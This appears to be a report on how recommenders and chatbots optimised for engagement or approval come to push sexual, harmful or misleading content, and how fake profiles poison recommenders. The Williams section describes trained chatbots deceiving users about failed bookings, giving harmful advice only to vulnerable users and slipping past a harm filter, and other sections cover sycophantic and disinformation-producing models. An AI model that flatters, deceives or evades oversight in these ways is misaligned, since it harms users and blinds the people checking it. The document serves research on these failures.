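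In a more recent investigation, the Spanish non-profit Maldita.es spent 35 days examining child sexual abuse material on TikTok and found 1,183 videos with more than 48 million views. Bellio (2026), in *Child Safety Enters Election Debate in Spain as TikTok Faces Scrutiny*, reports that TikTok quickly responded to the interactions of an account the team had created for the investigation, suggesting related searches, putting similar material in its main feed and encouraging it to follow people selling such material. The account also gained followers the team had never contacted, and the team concluded that TikTok was recommending the account to people who trade in this material.

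The test account had deliberately looked for the material, so its results are weak evidence of what ordinary users see. They do show that the system responded to a harmful interest by recommending more of the same. But it could recommend the videos only because they were still on the platform, so moderation was the more basic failure. TikTok said a preliminary review had found no evidence that it had missed large volumes of abuse material. On 13 November 2026, a Spanish prosecutor asked the courts to open a criminal investigation.

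### Videos that disguise what they are

In 2017, journalists and parents drew attention to YouTube videos that looked like children's programmes but showed familiar cartoon characters in violent, frightening or sexualised scenes. The controversy became known as Elsagate, after Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*. Some of the videos also appeared in YouTube Kids, an app meant for young children.

The makers of these videos used popular characters and the kind of titles that parents and children search for. A system that compares titles, pictures and audiences could easily group them with ordinary cartoons. Young children will also watch a strange video to the end without having chosen it or knowing how to leave it, which makes their watch time a particularly poor measure of what they or their parents want.

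YouTube closed channels, removed many of the videos and stopped advertising on others. Advertising had given creators a reason to produce such videos in bulk, much as it had rewarded the suggestive thumbnails of 2012. Elsagate was mainly a failure of moderation, made worse by a recommender that could not distinguish imitations from genuine videos. It is weaker evidence that YouTube's system learned to prefer sexual content, because the disguise would have attracted viewers even if nobody had wanted the content behind it.

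A 2020 study by Kostantinos Papadamou and colleagues estimated that a toddler who starts with a suitable video and follows ten recommendations has a 3.5% chance of encountering an inappropriate one, as summarized in *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (Eltaher, Gajula and colleagues, 2026). If a child followed ten recommendations a day with the same odds, this would happen about once a month. The 3.5% figure covers all kinds of disturbing videos, only some of which are sexual.

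Creators still disguise sexual promotion. NDTV's *TikTok-To-OnlyFans Pipeline* describes a study by the campaign groups Cease and Collective Shout of performers who sell sexual content on the subscription site OnlyFans. TikTok forbids them to promote it there, so they hint at it with code words and emojis in videos about make-up or daily routines. *TikTok accused of normalising sex industry via hidden OnlyFans promotion* (2026) adds that some use pet videos. A recommender is likely to show a popular make-up video to teenage girls, even if a moderator who understood the hints would have removed it.

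The researchers spent months viewing leading performers' posts and following TikTok's recommendations from there. Someone who starts with such posts will find more of them, so the study is better evidence of how the promotion works than of how many teenagers see it. TikTok replied that it strictly prohibits sexual content and designs its systems to keep unsuitable material from teenagers.

Court documents from 2026 suggest that TikTok employees repeatedly warned managers about the sexual exploitation of minors, according to NDTV, which cites an NPR report on depositions from March. Some objected that the company was profiting from live streams in which viewers paid for sexual content featuring minors. Depositions are sworn testimony that the other side can dispute, so they carry less weight than a court's findings. This testimony also concerns moderation and money, and doesn't measure how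 much the recommender contributed to the problem.

### Accounts registered as 13 and 18

Eltaher and colleagues tested whether TikTok, YouTube and Instagram show much less harmful material to accounts registered as children than to accounts registered as adults, as they would if age rules worked. They used 20 accounts, half registered as 13-year-olds and half as 18-year-olds. Some accounts only scrolled, watching each of 300 videos for about 20 seconds. On TikTok and YouTube, others stopped twice to search, first for everyday words such as "football" and then for riskier ones such as "fasting". No account liked, followed or commented.

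One researcher labelled each video, and others checked every video marked as harmful. The table gives the results. Sexual material falls under "sensitive and mature themes", and the figures for that category are sums of the paper's three levels of severity.

| Platform and behaviour | All harmful videos, age 13 | All harmful videos, age 18 | Sensitive themes, age 13 | Sensitive themes, age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
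| TikTok, scrolling | 7.8% | 5.7% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| TikTok, with searches | 7.8% | 4.7% | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| YouTube, scrolling | 15.0% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 2.3% |
| YouTube, with searches | 8.0% | 8.3% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Instagram, scrolling | 14.2% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 5.0% |

In four of the five comparisons, the younger accounts saw more harmful videos overall, but these rates don't measure sexual content specifically. Sensitive themes include violence and car crashes as well as some sexually suggestive videos, and on Instagram the adult accounts saw more videos with these themes. Most of the harmful videos were mild, and the mildest level included comedians joking about touchy subjects.

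Eltaher and colleagues suggest that younger users may engage more with extreme videos, which would teach the systems to show them more of these videos. They could not test this because their test accounts for both ages behaved the same way. The YouTube result also depends on the parental setting they chose. YouTube asked for a parent to set limits on the younger accounts, and the researchers picked the least restrictive option to imitate a child with little supervision.

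Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, found almost no difference by age in the share of harmful videos shown. They ran ten accounts of each age in Italy for four days and collected more than 7,000 videos. When the accounts only scrolled, the typical share of harmful videos was 2.3% for the younger accounts and 3.4% for the adults. In two further tests, where accounts searched for risky terms, the share rose to about 28% for both ages. TikTok sometimes blocked an English term such as "alcohol" for the younger account but returned results for the Italian word, which is a gap in moderation.

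These shares are rough because a language model judged the videos from their written descriptions alone. In a check of 100 videos, people agreed with the model on only 59% of those it marked as harmful.

Two of the younger accounts in Xue and colleagues' study had far higher shares than the rest, about 14% and 25%. The other study had only two accounts in each group, so one unusual account could easily create an apparent effect of age. For example, a group with one account at 25% and a typical one at 2.3% would average nearly 14%, close to the highest figures in the table. This comparison is loose because the studies labelled videos differently. It is safer to conclude that neither study found the large reduction for children that one would expect from the platforms' rules.

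### Telling the explanations apart

A test with four kinds of new account could separate the effects of learning from those of moderation. Half the accounts would register as 13-year-olds and half as 18-year-olds. Within each age group, half would skip every sexual video and half would watch each one to the end. The figures below are invented and show the number of sexual videos per hundred after an hour.

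| Registered age | Skips sexual videos | Watches sexual videos to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 4 | 30 |
| 13 | 3 | 18 |

In this example, learning raises the number of videos shown to the younger accounts from 3 to 18. The 3 videos shown to an account that always skips them come from the platform's defaults. Age rules reduce the number shown to accounts that watch them from 30 to 18, but make little difference to accounts that skip them. If the platform forbids all of these videos for 13-year-olds, both figures in the bottom row are also failures of moderation, which affects what is available to recommend.

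Each group would need many accounts because individual accounts vary so much. Researchers should also record how explicit the videos are, since sexual videos could become more extreme even if their number in a feed stays the same.

Automated accounts cannot measure demand because they have no preferences. A platform could privately ask adult users, after each of a random sample of videos they finish, whether they would like more like it. If many said no, watch time would be overstating their interest, although some people would hide what they want even in a private survey. Researchers could not ethically show children sexual videos for such a study, so they would have to rely on records of what children's feeds had already contained.

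Search suggestions allow a simpler test of demand. A platform could hide a sexual suggestion from a random half of adult users and compare how many people in each half search for the phrase. Suppose 100 in every 100,000 search for it without the suggestion and 900 do when the app suggests it. The suggestion would then account for eight in nine searches in the group that saw it.

A company could test whether a shared audience causes its recommender to show sexual videos beside innocent family videos. It could retrain a copy of the recommender without the views of people who often watch sexual content, then compare the two versions' recommendations beside those family videos. If the sexual videos disappeared from the copy's recommendations, the shared audience would be the cause. Outsiders cannot run this test because only the platform has the viewing records and the model.

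## Chatbots and generators trained on approval or attention

Unlike a recommender, a generative model can produce sexual or sensational material itself if training rewards it. In 2019, a programming mistake at OpenAI caused a language model to write only sexually explicit text.

### The GPT-2 sign error

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI researchers trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful way. Paid raters saw four continuations of a passage and picked the most positive and happy one. The researchers instructed them to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if its tone was positive. They then trained a reward model on the raters' choices and used its scores to train GPT-2 further.

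A high score does not guarantee readable text. When the researchers rewarded positive sentiment without any other constraint, the model wrote strings such as "easily easily easily". They therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original GPT-2:

R = r − βK

Here r is the reward model's score, and β sets the strength of the penalty. K measures how much more likely the trained model is than the original model to write the text. Gibberish gets a large penalty because the original model would almost never write it.

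A code change then introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The researchers' account is brief, but most likely the first reversal affected the whole formula, including the penalty, and the second restored the penalty. Training then favoured the text that raters would have liked least, while still discouraging gibberish. The invented figures below show the difference.

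| Continuation | Score (r) | Penalty (βK) | Intended reward (r − βK) | Whole formula reversed (−r + βK) | Only the score reversed (−r − βK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful sentence | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Sexually explicit sentence | −3 | 1 | −4 | 4 | 2 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 6 | −7 | 7 | −5 |

The cheerful sentence scores highest under the intended reward, gibberish scores highest if the whole formula is reversed, and the explicit sentence scores highest if only the score is reversed. GPT-2 quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when continuing innocent passages. The researchers were asleep during the training and found out when it had finished. They suggested giving raters a way to stop a training run, like the cord Toyota's factory workers can pull to halt the production line.

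The raters had rejected sexual text, so public taste did not cause this accident. But the accident shows how completely a reward can determine what a model writes. A reward model that has learned to recognise unwanted material can also train a generator to produce it.

The same project had a second problem, which was not caused by a bug. The researchers trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, using 60,000 comparisons by raters for each. The resulting models mostly copied whole sentences, yet raters preferred their summaries to ones written by people for 84% of the news articles and 96% of the Reddit posts. The researchers thought the human summaries captured the overall message better. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), raters wanted to work quickly, and checking whether a summary copied its source was a fast way to judge its accuracy.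 The copying did little harm because it kept most of the summaries accurate, but training had optimised for the raters' approval, which was a poor measure of a summary's quality.

### Learning from simulated users

Paid raters are expensive, while users rate answers for free with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users also know what they wanted from the conversation. But they may approve of an answer that flatters or deceives them. Feedback is called gameable when a model can get approval by such harmful means.

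In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a chatbot is trained on user feedback. Two of them, Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan, had earlier worked on a method for estimating how a recommender would change its users' tastes.

The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers. In each round, the chatbot talked to many simulated users, played by other language models. The simulated users' reactions served as ratings, and the researchers kept the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They then used a training method called KTO to make answers like the approved ones more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely. They repeated the process with the updated chatbot until approval stopped rising.

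The experiment had four settings. At first, all the simulated users gave gameable feedback.

| Setting | What won approval | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish and leave out the dangers |
| Booking a ticket | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | Claim success or steer the user away from booking |
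| Advice about a first harmful act, such as smoking | The user's enjoyment after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before this training, the chatbot's answers were almost entirely harmless, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. It increased similarly in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

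The political setting is the most relevant to the concern that feeds radicalise users. The chatbot already tended to agree with users, and training strengthened this tendency. It learned to endorse extreme positions when users already held them, but it didn't lead moderate users toward such positions. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that YouTube recommended extremist videos mostly alongside other extremist videos.

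### When only a few users are vulnerable

Few people seeking help with an addiction would reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Most gave sensible feedback, but a minority rewarded harmful advice. Even when this minority made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the others appropriate advice.

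Invented approval rates illustrate how a chatbot can gain approval by giving harmful answers only to vulnerable users. Suppose 90% of ordinary users approve of a responsible answer and 10% approve of a harmful one. Among the vulnerable 2% of users, 20% approve of the responsible answer and 90% approve of the harmful one.

| Chatbot's policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Responsible answers for everyone | 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 20% = 88.6% |
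| Harmful answers for everyone | 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 11.6% |
| Harmful answers for vulnerable users only | 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 90% = 90.0% |

Harmful answers lose far more approval than they gain if the chatbot cannot distinguish the two groups. But if it can, targeting the vulnerable group with them raises average approval by 1.4 percentage points, which a company that looked only at the average would see as a slight improvement.

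The simulation made the groups easy to distinguish because each conversation came with a description of the user, and the descriptions of vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues say the result also holds without such explicit hints. A real chatbot might find clues in earlier messages or in a stored memory of past conversations, but this experiment cannot show how reliable those clues would be.

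Using paid raters offers some protection against targeted manipulation. A model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. User feedback comes from the person in the conversation, which makes both helpful personalisation and targeted manipulation possible.

### Why safety training and filters helped only partly

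The researchers first tried adding ordinary safety training to each round, using published collections of better and worse answers. Even when this data made up 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting did not fall by much.

Continued safety training improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), but the scores were misleading. Even without the added safety data, the chatbots trained on gameable feedback often scored about as well as the original model, and the one trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse. The tests did not include the kinds of conversation in which the chatbots had learned to behave badly. The safety examples may have failed for a similar reason, since they taught good behaviour in general while the simulated users kept rewarding harm in particular situations.

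The second remedy used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before they could serve as good examples. The researchers tried several versions, including one with a five-point scale of harm and one that used the rejected answers as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best everywhere.

In the booking setting, the filter caught false claims that a booking had succeeded, so the chatbot stopped making them. It learned instead to deceive users by raising doubts about the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. Users would soon discover that a booking had failed, but they might never realise that the chatbot had talked them out of making one.

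A filter also lets borderline cases through. In the therapy and political settings, the GPT-4o-mini filter detected most of the openly harmful answers, but the chatbot still became harmful by training on milder ones that passed the filter. In the booking and advice settings, the filter missed much of the harm.

Williams and colleagues also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering. The chatbot almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so it is weak evidence of an intention to manipulate. But it suggests that a company could not rely on reading the reasoning to detect the problem.

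The study's main weakness is that it used simulated users, whom the researchers told how to react. The researchers acknowledge that the advice setting was unrealistic, because users who tried the harmful act were certain to enjoy it. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers. They also cite a study from the same period by Wen and colleagues, who found that training on raters' approval can teach a model to mislead human evaluators on factual and coding questions. Their finding supports the general mechanism with real people, although the stakes were lower and the evaluators were not seeking personal advice.

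### OpenAI's withdrawn update

A related problem reached a very large audience in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

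OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

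A weighted sum can tip in this way even if every signal is useful. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has a share w of the total weight, the combined scores are:

honest answer = 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w

flattering answer = 0.5 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w

The honest answer scores higher until w reaches about 0.43, after which the flattering one does. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not given the actual weights in its account.

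OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. The new model generally did well on standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model, while some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The trial had a basic limitation because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the training. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, both the training and the trial will favour a flattering model. An independent measure, such as specialists' ratings of advice given to distressed users, would have been more likely to reveal the fault.

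OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In the fuller account it also promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch.

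This is the clearest case of user approval contributing to harmful behaviour in a widely used chatbot, because OpenAI itself identified the thumbs-up signal as a factor. However, OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It did not publish an experiment that removed only that signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the shift came from user feedback. Its account also does not report how often the model gave harmful answers or whether those answers changed what people did.

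### Selecting replies that keep people talking

A company can also train a chatbot for attention, without asking users whether they approve of its replies. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research, which runs an app where people talk to fictional characters, did this in 2023. The chatbot was GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model that Chai had trained further on novels because training on ordinary conversations produced dull replies.

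The reward model learned from what users did after each reply. One version counted a reply as engaging if the user kept talking, another if the user did not press the button for a different reply, and a third only if both were true. When someone sent a message, the chatbot generated four replies, and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest.

Chai compared each version with the same chatbot without a reward model, assigning at least 10,000 new users to each and following them for 30 days.

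| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative, so if 10 in every 100 users had still been active after a month, an increase of 30.3% would raise that to 13. The version that produced the longest conversations was the worst of the three at bringing people back, which again shows that an immediate reaction can be a poor measure of longer-term interest. The experiment is strong evidence that selecting replies can increase engagement, since it compared large groups of real users. The paper is less reliable on some details and reads like a draft, with an "X" in place of several results.

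This system worked more like a recommender than like the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained. Chai did not change GPT-J itself, only which of its replies people saw. Selection can still change a conversation considerably. Suppose one in ten of a chatbot's replies is flirtatious and the reward model always prefers those. With N replies to choose from, the chance of showing a flirtatious one is:

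1 − (1 − 0.1)^N

With four replies, the share of flirtatious messages rises from 10% to 34%. With 16, which Chai also tested, it would be 81%. Chai planned to repeatedly retrain both the chatbot and the reward model on recent conversations, which would close the feedback loop.

Irvine and colleagues did not report whether the selected replies were more sexual, emotional or extreme than the others, so the experiment shows that selecting replies for attention works commercially, but not what kind of content this favoured. A reward model that predicts whether people will continue talking might select jokes, cliffhangers or romance.

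### Competing for a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that would win over an audience, then checked the output for harmful changes. According to the abstract, a 7.5% boost in engagement on social media came with 188.6% more disinformation.

For the social media task, two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote posts about news articles. Twenty readers, simulated by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, chose which of two posts about the same article they preferred. The researchers then trained each model on the winning posts. In a second method, each model also learned to predict the readers' comments on both posts.

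Engagement here means winning such a comparison. No one measured clicks, shares or reading time. After training with the readers' comments, Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained version 57.5% of the time.

The disinformation figure is a rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or from about 17 to 49 of the 1,024 test posts. The trained Qwen still produced less disinformation than Llama did before training. Some of the errors were small. In one, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post put the number at 80.

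El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated readers described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, instead of by biographies.

| Model and type of reader | Win rate after training with comments | Disinformation before | Disinformation after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, biographies | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Qwen, demographic profiles | 55.7% | 2.70% | 4.79% | +77.4% |
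| Llama, biographies | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

Both Qwen rows end at the same rate. The increase looks much smaller in the second row only because its starting rate was higher, even though neither audience had influenced the model yet. A difference that large before training suggests that the percentage increases are imprecise.

The experiment produced eight results for social media, one for each combination of model, training method and audience. The trained posts won more often in all eight, but disinformation rose in three and fell in five. The experiment therefore does not support a general rule that more engaging posts contain more disinformation.

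The evidence is more consistent for the other two tasks, where misleading claims in sales pitches and populist language in election messages increased in all eight cases. With the biographical readers, for example, the share of Qwen's election messages containing populist language rose from 26.7% to about 30%. One trained model replaced a vague promise to defend the constitution with an attack on "the radical progressive left". Such language is common in many campaigns and would not count as extreme under this report's definition, but it makes the messages more hostile.

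Invented details may have succeeded because the simulated readers saw only the posts and could not compare them with the article. El and Zou point out that real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish a false claim. They tested one set of sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This closely matched the simulation, but the test measured only whether the pitches were more appealing, not whether real audiences reward deception. El and Zou did not test news or political content on people.

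GPT-4o classified posts by whether they contained disinformation. Its labels matched human judgements on 18 of the 20 posts checked. That accuracy is reasonable, but the sample is too small to give a precise error rate, which matters when fewer than one post in ten is labelled as disinformation.

People who mass-produce posts for real feeds could create the same pressure without training a model, by keeping only the prompts that bring the most views.

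### Sexual messages from Replika

Companion chatbots are designed to offer friendship, emotional support or romance through long, intimate conversations. Replika, which the American company Luka released in 2017, is one of the best known and had more than 10 million registered users by October 2024. Many people have complained that it made unwanted sexual advances.

Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika from Google's app store, written between September 2017 and October 2023. They removed very short and long ones and kept the 35,105 that were negative. A language model searched these for complaints of sexual harassment, and people checked the ones it found, leaving 800, or 2.3% of the negative reviews.

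The percentage does not show how often Replika made unwanted advances, because most users never write a review and some who do may leave out an embarrassing experience. Researchers also did not check most of the reviews that the language model had rejected, so they may have missed some complaints. The reviews are better evidence of what the advances were like than of how common they were.

In 177 of the 800 complaints, users said the behaviour continued after they had objected. Some had refused plainly, told the chatbot they were in a relationship, or chosen a setting such as "friend" or "brother". Another 106 described unwanted exchanges of photos, and 21 reviewers said they were minors.

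Several reviewers had repeatedly pressed the downvote button without any effect. If Replika had learned effectively from each person's ratings, it should have stopped flirting with these reviewers. But a single model that learns from everyone's ratings could keep flirting with them. If 70 people approve of flirtation and 30 reject it, training on the combined ratings may increase it for all 100. Alternatively, the downvotes may have had little influence on the model.

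The timing of the complaints is some evidence that user feedback played a part. Replika used versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 from 2020. By August 2021, according to Luka's chief executive, it was using the company's own version of GPT-2, trained on user feedback. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest that the move to this less restricted model may have contributed to a rise in complaints.

Other changes are equally good explanations. A larger increase in complaints came around September 2022, when Replika's characters began to send selfies, including erotic ones. Complaints peaked at 2.97% of a month's reviews, apparently in December 2022, when the company extended erotic selfies to male characters. (The article gives the date as December 2023, but its data end two months earlier.) After Italy's data protection authority took action against Replika, the company restricted erotic role-play, and complaints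 fell sharply.

The company behind Replika also had a direct commercial reason to introduce sexual content. In 93 of the complaints, users said the chatbot began a romantic or sexual exchange and then asked them to pay for a subscription to continue. Some received a blurred picture with an offer to unlock it. This behaviour could come from a sales strategy the company designed, without any learning from engagement.

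In 79 complaints, users also described sexual messages near the start of their conversations, in one case within five minutes. The chatbot could hardly have learned a sexual interest from those users that quickly. The messages may have come from training on earlier users' ratings, from the original training text, or from the company's instructions. Similarly, new TikTok accounts received sexual search suggestions before they had any history.

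Neither the Replika reviews nor Chai's experiment shows that training on engagement made a companion chatbot more sexual. The reviews record the behaviour but do not isolate its cause, and Chai changed which replies people saw but did not report how sexual those replies were. For a better test, researchers could give new adult users one of two versions of the same companion, identical except that one had been trained on ratings or conversation length. They could then count how often each version introduced sex into a conversation that the user had kept neutral. They would have to switch off paid sexual features in both versions to separate the effects of learning from those of marketing.

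### Image generators tuned on human ratings

Developers can train an image generator on approval in the same way, using raters' choices between two pictures made from the same description. If raters tend to choose pictures of attractive or lightly dressed people, the generator could start producing such pictures even when the description mentions neither trait.

A formula that Ziegler and colleagues give for text shows how a slight preference could have a large effect. Under a reward with a penalty like the one for GPT-2, the best possible model produces each output with this probability:

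new probability ∝ original probability × e^(r/β)

Suppose 10% of a generator's pictures of people are sexualised, and raters prefer a sexualised picture to an ordinary one 55% of the time. The usual model of such choices gives the sexualised picture a score about 0.2 higher. With a fairly strong penalty (β = 0.5), the optimal model would make 14% of its pictures sexualised. With a weaker one (β = 0.1), the share would be 45%, even with the same rater preferences. Actual training may stop well short of this optimum, as it did in one of the GPT-2 experiments.

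By the same calculation, if raters prefer the ordinary picture 55% of the time, training with a weak penalty would reduce the sexualised share from 10% to about 1.5%. The instructions to raters could therefore determine whether that share rises or falls. OpenAI told its raters in 2019 to reject sexual text, whereas raters who simply pick the more appealing picture might unintentionally reward sexualised ones.

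None of the experiments described here trained an image generator, so they provide no evidence that this has happened. Researchers could test this by giving a generator the same everyday descriptions, such as "a nurse at work", before and after tuning it on ratings. People who did not know which version made each picture would then judge how sexualised it was. Researchers would also need a third version with the same amount of extra training but no ratings, because the extra training pictures could themselves change what the generator produces.

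## Manipulation by users and outsiders

Some people click, like or rate items to change what a recommender shows. Data poisoning means feeding a learning system false or strategic data to change its behaviour. A film company may do this to get its film recommended, and a political campaign may do it to get its candidate into more feeds. Ordinary users also adjust their clicks to improve their own feeds, usually without deceiving anyone. Creators who make whatever the ranking favours are a separate case, because the reactions to their work are real.

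### How a few invented profiles raise a film

Many early recommenders used the ratings of people with similar tastes to predict how a person would rate a film. Suppose the system is deciding whether to recommend a film to Anna, and Ben and Carla, who share her tastes, disliked it. Someone who wants to promote the film adds fake profiles that rate other films much as Anna does but give this one top marks.

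| Profile | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 | Promoted film | Average | Promoted film compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | not seen | 3.0 | |
| Ben | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | −0.8 |
| Carla | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | −0.8 |
| Each invented profile | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3.4 | +1.6 |

Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, give a standard formula for the prediction:

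predicted rating = Anna's average + [sum of similarity × (neighbour's rating − neighbour's average)] ÷ [sum of similarities]

All the neighbours here are equally similar to Anna, so the system averages the last column and adds 3.0. Without invented profiles, it predicts that she would rate the film 2.2. One invented profile raises the prediction to 3.0, two raise it to 3.4 and ten to 4.2. Anna may then see the film near the top of her list, although all the real users similar to her disliked it.

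Invented profiles have to resemble the people they are meant to influence, because the system in this example ignores people with dissimilar tastes. They also have more effect on an obscure film, which has fewer genuine ratings to outweigh.

Lam and Riedl called such attacks shilling, after the accomplices who pretend to be satisfied customers. They tested shilling on a copy of data from MovieLens, their research group's film-recommendation site. The data included 7,463 users and about a million ratings. They chose 22 films to promote and added 25, 50 or 100 invented users, or 0.3% to 1.3% of the number of real users.

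Adding 100 invented users whose ratings stayed close to each film's average raised predictions for the 22 promoted films by 1.3 points. The number of these films in a typical user's top 40 rose from about 0.6 to about 11.

A second recommender, which matched films instead of people, was much harder to manipulate. It predicts Anna's rating from the ratings she gave to similar films. Invented users can affect which films count as similar, but they cannot change Anna's own ratings. Even after the strongest attempt to promote the films, top-40 lists contained fewer than one of them on average.

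The site's operators could easily have missed the attack, because they usually judged a recommender by its average error across all films, which never rose by more than 0.023 points. But Lam and Riedl made no effort to hide the invented users. Anyone who looked at individual profiles would have noticed that each one had rated all the other films in the collection, more than 3,000 in total.

### Smaller attacks and harder detection

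Later researchers used programs to design the fake profiles. In a typical attack of this kind, the attacker trains an imitation of the target system on public data. A program then adjusts the profiles until the imitation recommends the chosen item, and the attacker hopes the real system will do the same.

These attacks still seemed to need too many accounts to be practical on a large platform. According to Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, earlier methods typically required fake users equal to at least 1% of the real ones, or 10,000 accounts on a service with a million users. Their method works with 0.05%, or 500 accounts. The fake users promote a second item that the intended audience is already likely to enjoy and link it to the target item, so the system learns to recommend both to the same people.

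The effect was small. In a test with Amazon book data and fake users equal to 0.1% of the real ones, the promoted book appeared in the top 20 recommendations for 1.14% of the targeted users. With half as many fake users, the figure was 0.38%. The most similar earlier method didn't get the book into any targeted user's top 20 in either case. The result shows that an attack can have some effect with very few accounts, but not that 500 accounts could make a book popular.

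Attackers have made their fake profiles more convincing to avoid detection. A company can look for accounts that agree with one another too closely, act in bursts or rate unusual combinations of items. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) describes an attack that adds written reviews to the fake ratings. The reviews give plausible reasons for the ratings and may also persuade human readers. However, the paper notes that an attack designed mainly to look natural may work less well on a system that the attacker has not seen.

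Small attacks are also hard to police without punishing real people. Suppose 500 of a platform's million accounts are fake, and its detector catches 90% of the fakes but also flags 1% of genuine accounts. It would flag 450 fakes and almost 10,000 genuine accounts, so about 96% of the flagged accounts would belong to real people. The company would therefore need further checks before removing any.

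Laboratory results probably overstate what outsiders can do to a large platform's recommender as a whole. *Spattack* (2025) criticises many earlier attacks for having limited effects and assuming that the attacker can see most or all of the system's data. Mao and colleagues assume only partial access, but they did not test their method against a platform's full defences, such as limits on registration and checks for automated behaviour. If a recommender learns from watch time, fake users must also imitate viewing, which takes longer than entering a rating.

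An attacker may need to change the system's estimate of only one new video. If such a video typically has about three likes after 300 showings, thirty bought likes would look like ten times the normal response, even if they came from a negligible share of the platform's accounts. Whether this works depends on how quickly the platform discounts suspicious accounts, which companies rarely disclose.

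### Troll farms on Facebook

Outsiders can also manipulate recommendation systems by attracting real engagement. Troll farms are organised groups that run many pages or accounts to spread provocative posts, for money or political ends. Jeff Allen, then a data scientist at Facebook, wrote an internal report on them in October 2019, and MIT Technology Review published its findings in September 2021.

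Groups in Kosovo and North Macedonia ran most of the pages that Allen examined. The pages reached about 140 million Americans a month, three quarters of whom had never followed any of them. Together, the troll farms' pages for Christian Americans reached 75 million people a month, more than any other Christian page on Facebook in the United States. The groups often copied posts that had already gone viral, so they didn't have to work out for themselves what the ranking favoured.

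The share of people who had never followed the pages is the most useful figure for judging the system's role, because those people must have received the posts another way, such as through a friend's share or a recommendation. Allen blamed the platform for the pages' reach, since most of their audience had not chosen to follow them. His data are good evidence that Facebook's design spread the posts well beyond the pages' followers, but they do not separate the effect of the ranking from that of people's decisions to share.

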